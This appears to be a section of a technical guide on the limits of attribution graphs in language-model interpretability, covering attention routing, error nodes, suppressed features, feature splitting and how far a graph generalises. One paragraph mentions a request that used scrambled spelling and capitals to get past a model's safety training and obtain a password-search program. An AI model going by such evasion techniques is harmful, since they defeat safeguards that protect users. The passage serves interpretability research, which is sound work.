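### Longer prompts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 short text sequences, a number limited by the resources needed to generate graphs. Anthropic said in its summary that handling the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning would require better methods and perhaps AI help in interpreting the results.

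Longer texts take more work to explain because they have more output tokens and each token's graph is larger, since it covers more positions. A 1,000-token answer has 1,000 possible graphs, and reading them all at one to two hours each would take six months to a year of full-time work. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to explain.

In the poetry study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They traced the graph for "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it", where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. To check the finding, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green" at each token in turn. This affected the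 final word only at the line break.

So one graph, for a well-chosen word, was enough to locate an important step several words earlier. In several studies, Lindsey and colleagues saw models store information on line breaks, periods and other punctuation. For example, features for harmful requests were often active on the line breaks after the user's message. In a long prompt, it makes sense to check these tokens first, although a reader who relies on them could miss information stored elsewhere.

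#### Displays that save space

In the Haiku graphs, unlike those of the 18-layer model, the viewer combines all the error nodes at a token into one, which helps with longer prompts. If it did the same for the 18-layer model, which has 17 MLP layers, a 20-token prompt would have 20 error nodes instead of up to 340. The combined node still shows how much of the input at that token is unexplained, but not at which layer the explanation fails.

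The Haiku graphs also place nodes differently: a node's height shows the length of the longest path to it from the prompt tokens, instead of its layer. Edges still point upward, so the order of the steps is easier to see. But a reader can no longer tell a feature's layer from its height, and the layer matters when choosing where to end a steering experiment or deciding how much to trust the list of promoted tokens.

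Merging a feature's nodes across positions, as *DifFRACT* does for images, saves much more space. When a feature repeats, its nodes tend to have similar edges, which suggests that merging them would often be safe for text too. It would not be safe where the nodes belong to different steps, as on "Dallas" and "is" in the Dallas graph. A viewer could merge a feature's nodes only when they are on neighboring tokens and have similar edges, and let the user split them again.

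Automatic grouping doesn't yet solve the problem. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports medium confidence in its pipeline for short factual prompts and low confidence that it would generalize to long chains of reasoning without changes. Circuit-tracer's default cap adds to the difficulty by leaving features out of graphs for prompts longer than about 75 tokens.

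### An estimate for each size

The three estimates rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Size | Estimate for one graph | Basis | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | At least 2,000 to 3,000 features | Existing graphs and the addition page | Firm, and the true limit may be much higher |
| Inspected | 30 to 240 features in one to two hours | Self-reported times and an assumed reading pace | Weak, could be off by a factor of two or more |
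| In the explanation | About 35 features in about 7 groups | 15 graphs of Gemma-2 2B that people annotated | Firm as a record of practice, untested as a limit |

The figure for explanations may depend on the prompts as much as on how much readers can follow. Most of the annotated graphs cover simple tasks on a small model, and a harder task might need more groups. Annotators may also stop once they have a clear explanation, well before they reach the limit of what they could follow.

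For a first study, a researcher can reasonably plan for a prompt of a few dozen words, prune the graph to between 100 and 200 nodes, and expect to read about half of them. It is sensible to prepare several prompts and allow a full day for each explanation, including the steering experiments. Anyone who needs to understand a longer text should first choose which of its words to graph.

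## Problems that a better view does not solve

A small, well-labelled and carefully grouped graph can still lack the step that a researcher wants to explain. More time in the viewer won't reveal a step that the method left out when it built the graph. Ameisen and colleagues documented most of these gaps when they introduced the method, often with a prompt on which it fails.

### Why the model attended to a particular word

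An attribution graph does not show why an attention head attended to one word instead of another, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, strong edges run from "Sally" features on the earlier word to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name, which a reader could guess from the prompt, but not how it chose which word to copy.

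Much simpler models can predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt" using induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word. Older methods could recover why these heads attend to "Sally", so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backward on this prompt.

The graph for a multiple-choice question leaves out even more. The team asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered B. The main path in the graph starts at a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and leads to the output "B". Nothing on this path concerns the war or the year. The team then found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role. These features act through the attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show what they do.

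When the strongest path to the answer begins at an earlier copy of the answer, such as the same name, letter or number, the graph does not show why the model attended to that copy. Raising the pruning threshold adds nodes but not this explanation, because no edge, even in the full graph, represents an effect on attention.

#### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a remedy at Anthropic. A head's raw score for two positions is the dot product of a query vector, computed at the position that receives information, and a key vector, computed at the position that supplies it. Each vector is approximately a sum over the features active at its position. The score therefore splits into one term for every pair of features, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets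 out:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \sum_j z_i z_j \, (q_i \cdot k_j) + \text{other terms}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations of one feature at the query position and one at the key position, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are those features' directions after the head's query and key projections, and $d$ is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors. The other terms come from constants and from the features' reconstruction error.

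Kamath and colleagues applied this to a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". They found two kinds of pairs that contribute independently. The numbers below are invented to show how such a score adds up.

| Query feature, on the last "Mary" | Key feature, on "Sue" | Activations | Pair weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | "token after 'Mary'" | 3 and 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
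| "name of an aunt or uncle" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| "Mary" | "name of an aunt or uncle" | 3 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | "token after 'Mary'" | 2 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Two of the four pairs supply 89% of the score of 6.05, so a researcher can explain this head by reading only those two.

Real lists are far longer, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for a single pair of positions. Doubling the active features to 200 raises this to 40,000, whereas a feature's list of inputs in an ordinary graph would only double. The interface sorts the pairs from largest to smallest. A short list of the largest pairs can still cover little of the attention score, so it helps to know how much of the score the list leaves out. *Decomposing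 Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores in a related way and reports how much of each score stays unexplained.

A researcher also has to know which heads carried an edge. Information can travel between transcoder features several layers apart through many chains of heads. With eight heads per layer and a gap of five layers, there are at least 9⁵ = 59,049 routes, since information can pass through any one of the eight heads or none at each layer. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. However, effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the exact prompt.

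On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads appear to combine a general preference for names with a specific one for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where certain heads (roughly 3–10% of the total) computed their keys, made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic aunt names instead. On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. An attempt to trace why those features were active on "1945" was limited because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

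Another of their examples shows how misleading ordinary edges can be. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the prompt says red. In both graphs, the deciding feature takes strong input from fairly generic noun features on "banana", so these edges don't explain why the answers differ. But different heads carry the edge in each graph, with one set attending to "banana" when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query inputs of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

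The method still explains one position at a time, although positions compete for attention. A raw score of 4 for "Sally" gives it 88% of the attention if the only other position scores 2, but 50% if the other position also scores 4. The list of pairs for "Sally" is the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find which ones matter.

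#### Tools since 2025

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey, notes that the standard graphs still do not explain attention routing. Several projects offer partial replacements.

The triangular attention units in Neuronpedia's Qwen3-1.7B graphs come from a method called Lorsa, which the site documents in *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Lorsa as a sparse replacement for whole attention layers and reports cleaner versions of known behaviors such as induction.

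In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) question whether units like Lorsa's are the right ones. Each Lorsa unit writes in a single direction, so a behavior such as copying any word may be spread over many units. The HeadVis tool shows what one head does across a large body of text, along with the feature pairs behind its attention. Its frontend is open source, and a public demo covers all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, but researchers who want to use it on another model have to build the server and the preprocessing themselves.

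*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does not use replacement models. Its method, ACC++, looks for the contributions from earlier components that cause a head to attend to a word. It removes these contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold, which accounts for competition between positions. On a task about naming the right person, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges. The nodes are whole components, so readers have to rely on descriptions of the edges, written by a language model, to interpret the circuit. Only 31% of the edges' signals in Gemma-2 2B passed the paper's interpretability test, compared with 63% in GPT-2 Small.

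Researchers can also change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B until it used only 0.44% of its attention connections, which raised its prediction loss slightly. Fewer heads then carry each edge of an attribution graph. But the explanation applies to the fine-tuned model, and anyone using it to understand the original would have to show that the two work alike.

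### Error nodes that block the path

A trace has to stop when it reaches an error node. This is a minor problem on ordinary text but can make the trace useless on unusual text, because the transcoder was trained on ordinary text. Even on ordinary text, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a request to Haiku for a program that searches for passwords. The request used scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safety training. Haiku refused. Refusal features were active at the start of its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

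Users can at least see this failure, because the graph contains error nodes and has a low completeness score. Pruning more heavily hides the error nodes but does not recover the computation they stand in for.

Improving the transcoder only as much as *Cross-Layer TopK* does wouldn't fix the graph for a prompt where almost everything is error. Training on scrambled text might help more, but it requires a new transcoder.

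A graph that keeps all of the model's own neurons has no such errors, which is why *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives full MLPs a replacement score of 1.0. But when it limited both the neurons and Google's Gemma Scope transcoders to between 10 and 100 active units per token, a practical size for reading, the transcoders scored higher. This suggests that it is hard to make a neuron graph both complete and readable.

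An approach that takes less work is to restore the normal spelling one word at a time and study the most scrambled version that the transcoder still handles. This gives only indirect evidence about the original prompt, since the model may recognize a readable "passwords" through a different mechanism.

### Features that are absent because something suppressed them

Attribution graphs show only active features, a tiny fraction of those in the transcoder. Leaving out the inactive features makes the graph readable, but it assumes that they did not affect the output.

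Haiku's handling of names breaks this assumption. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has an activation threshold of 1 and receives +3 from the form of the question and −4 from a "known person" feature. Its total is −1, so it is inactive, and the graph omits it along with both of its inputs. Without the "known person" input, it would be active at 3 and might make the model decline to answer. A researcher therefore needs this missing node to explain why the model answered.

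The answers to questions about why a model did *not* refuse, hedge or choose another answer often depend on suppressed features. The interface does not warn researchers about this, so they have to recognize such questions themselves.

Ameisen and colleagues solved this case by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known name, such as Michael Jordan, and one about an invented name, such as Michael Batkin. They concentrated on the features active in at least one prompt of a pair. A researcher can do the same by listing the features active in only one of two closely matched prompts and adding them to the other prompt's graph as inactive nodes. This works only if the researcher can guess which change to the prompt matters, so it limits exploration without a hypothesis.

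They also suggest an unsupervised search that suppresses each active feature in turn and records what becomes active. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per token would need 2,000 runs, which is feasible on a small model. The search would miss a feature that two others both suppress, because removing either one alone would leave it inactive.

Paired prompts also expose the opposite problem, features or components that are prominent but irrelevant. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced how much each component of GPT-2 contributed to the answer on a task with a known circuit, then repeated the trace on matched prompts without the task. Components in layers 2 to 6 that were known to matter appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Components in the first layer received high credit on both sets of prompts. In a single graph,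 both kinds would have looked important.

### Features that are too specific

No single feature was active on all twelve of the "during" prompts. Someone who compares feature numbers across the twelve graphs will find no shared step, and may wrongly conclude that the model has no common way of producing the word.

In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several more specific features. A related problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so the general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover. For example, a "U.S. cities" feature may be inactive for New York and Los Angeles. A graph for a prompt about New York would then lack that feature even if the model treats New York like any other U.S. city.

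Feature splitting shows up on screen as several nodes with the same label at the same token. Feature absorption is harder to see, since the only sign is that an expected feature is missing. Better labels don't fix either problem, because the labels may already be accurate while the features themselves are too narrow.

A smaller transcoder usually has more general features, but it captures less of the computation, so the graph has more error nodes. The usual workaround is to group related features into supernodes. This works well within one prompt, but the next prompt may activate different features, so the researcher has to regroup by hand and justify treating the two groups as the same. Ameisen and colleagues expect that a real solution needs transcoders with features at several levels of generality, and they point to "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which build in such a hierarchy, as a possible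 route.

### Mechanisms that differ from the model's own

A transcoder could match every MLP output on its training texts and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. The difference would show only on other inputs. Cross-layer transcoders add to this risk because they merge steps that the model computes separately.

Addition may be an example. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The attribution graphs for addition contain lookup-table features instead. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures of this kind, because their training rewards preserving information but not geometry. Ameisen and colleagues see less conflict, and describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same method. Inspecting the graph can't show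 which account is right, because it looks complete and its labels make sense either way.

#### How closely the two models agree

Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the original 18-layer model and to the local replacement model, then compared the effects layer by layer. They kept the attention patterns fixed in both. The two models match exactly before the change, so any difference afterward reflects how they respond to it.

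One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length of either. The two figures are therefore consistent with a replacement model that gets the size of the effect about right and the direction partly wrong.

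The direction drifted gradually over later layers, and the size could be badly wrong. The team suspects that the size errors arise because the local replacement model lacks the normalization that rescales activations in the original model. Larger transcoders were slightly worse on direction and more clearly worse on size, so using them to reduce error nodes, as is usual, may make this problem worse. Per-layer transcoders had similar results on direction.

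An easier test gave a seemingly more encouraging result, a rank correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the effect of switching off a feature. The team held each change over three layers, starting at the feature's own. The test covered only features already in the graph, ignored the sign of each effect, and checked only whether the order of the effects was right. The graph's ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking of real effects (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

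The measurements support using a graph to decide which features to test and trusting what it shows about a few layers. They don't support trusting a long chain of steps without direct evidence for each one. Steering the original model and checking every later step would provide that evidence.

### One prompt and the general mechanism

A graph that is accurate for one prompt may not describe how the model handles the task across prompts. Franco and colleagues studied a task in which two people go to a store, one gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name the other person. In GPT-2, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, it changed with small differences in wording. When the team translated the task, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

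Luger and colleagues give a clearer example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one attention head attends from the second part to the first. The head's feature pairs on individual examples suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the team tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had revealed.

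They also re-examined a head that earlier work had identified from its role in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to mark whichever earlier content the model is about to repeat, such as the right option in a test or the speaker in a dialogue.

The display does not show how far a mechanism extends, so researchers have to test more prompts, chosen to break the proposed rule. If a mechanism appears in ten out of ten prompts, it could still be absent from up to 26% of similar prompts, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 out of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. These limits don't apply to prompts with a different format or language, so a varied set is more useful than a large one. Lindsey and colleagues hope that future software will merge graphs from many prompts automatically.

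### The reply that graphs only suggest hypotheses

The method's developers, Lindsey and colleagues, answer these objections in general terms by presenting attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then check and refine with interventions. They compare this to biology, where careful records of the differences between finches' beaks came before the theory of evolution. On this view, a tool that suggests mechanisms is useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

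Testing is a good answer to the objection that graphs can be wrong. It is a weaker answer when the graph omits something, because a test can check only what someone has proposed.

| Failure | What the graph suggests | Would testing that suggestion reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The model copied "Sally" | No, the test would succeed |
| Error nodes | Nothing beyond the blocked step | There is nothing to test |
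| Inactive features | A role for the active features only | No, unless the test includes a paired prompt |
| Split features | A mechanism with narrow parts | Yes, if the test uses other prompts |
| Different mechanism | A sequence of steps | Often, if the test measures the later steps |
| One prompt | A mechanism for that prompt | Yes, if the test uses other prompts |

Attention is the hardest case for defending circuit graphs. Suppressing the "Sally" features on the earlier word would probably stop the model from saying "Sally", which would confirm the graph but not explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem in their published examples by choosing prompts where attention wasn't the crux. They also report many prompts where attention made the graph essentially useless, and they suspect that such circuits are common.

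The defense is stronger for split features, different mechanisms and single prompts, because ordinary experiments can expose all three problems. But it depends on researchers running those experiments. Steering one group on the original prompt is the quickest test and the one Neuronpedia makes easiest, but it doesn't show what happens on other prompts.

### When to abandon a graph

A researcher should stop working on a graph if any of these conditions holds. The cutoffs are judgments, not measured limits.

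- The strongest path to the answer starts at an earlier copy of the answer. Use a tool that explains attention, such as Neuronpedia's Qwen3-1.7B graphs or HeadVis.
- More than half of the absolute input to a feature that the explanation needs comes from error nodes, and a second transcoder set gives the same result. Simplify the prompt or choose another.
- The question is why the model did not do something. Write a matched prompt on which it does, and compare the active features.
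- The same kind of step uses entirely different features after a trivial rewording, and no grouping covers both versions. Test the step with interventions that don't depend on individual features, such as copying activations from one prompt to another.
- Steering a group changes the nodes right after it but not the later steps that the diagram predicts, or random features change the answer just as much. Discard that path.
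- The claim concerns a whole task, and the mechanism fails on several prompts in a new format. Narrow the claim to the format where it holds, or study the task with a method that uses many prompts from the start.
- Two hours of tracing have produced no prediction that an experiment could prove wrong. Move to a different prompt.
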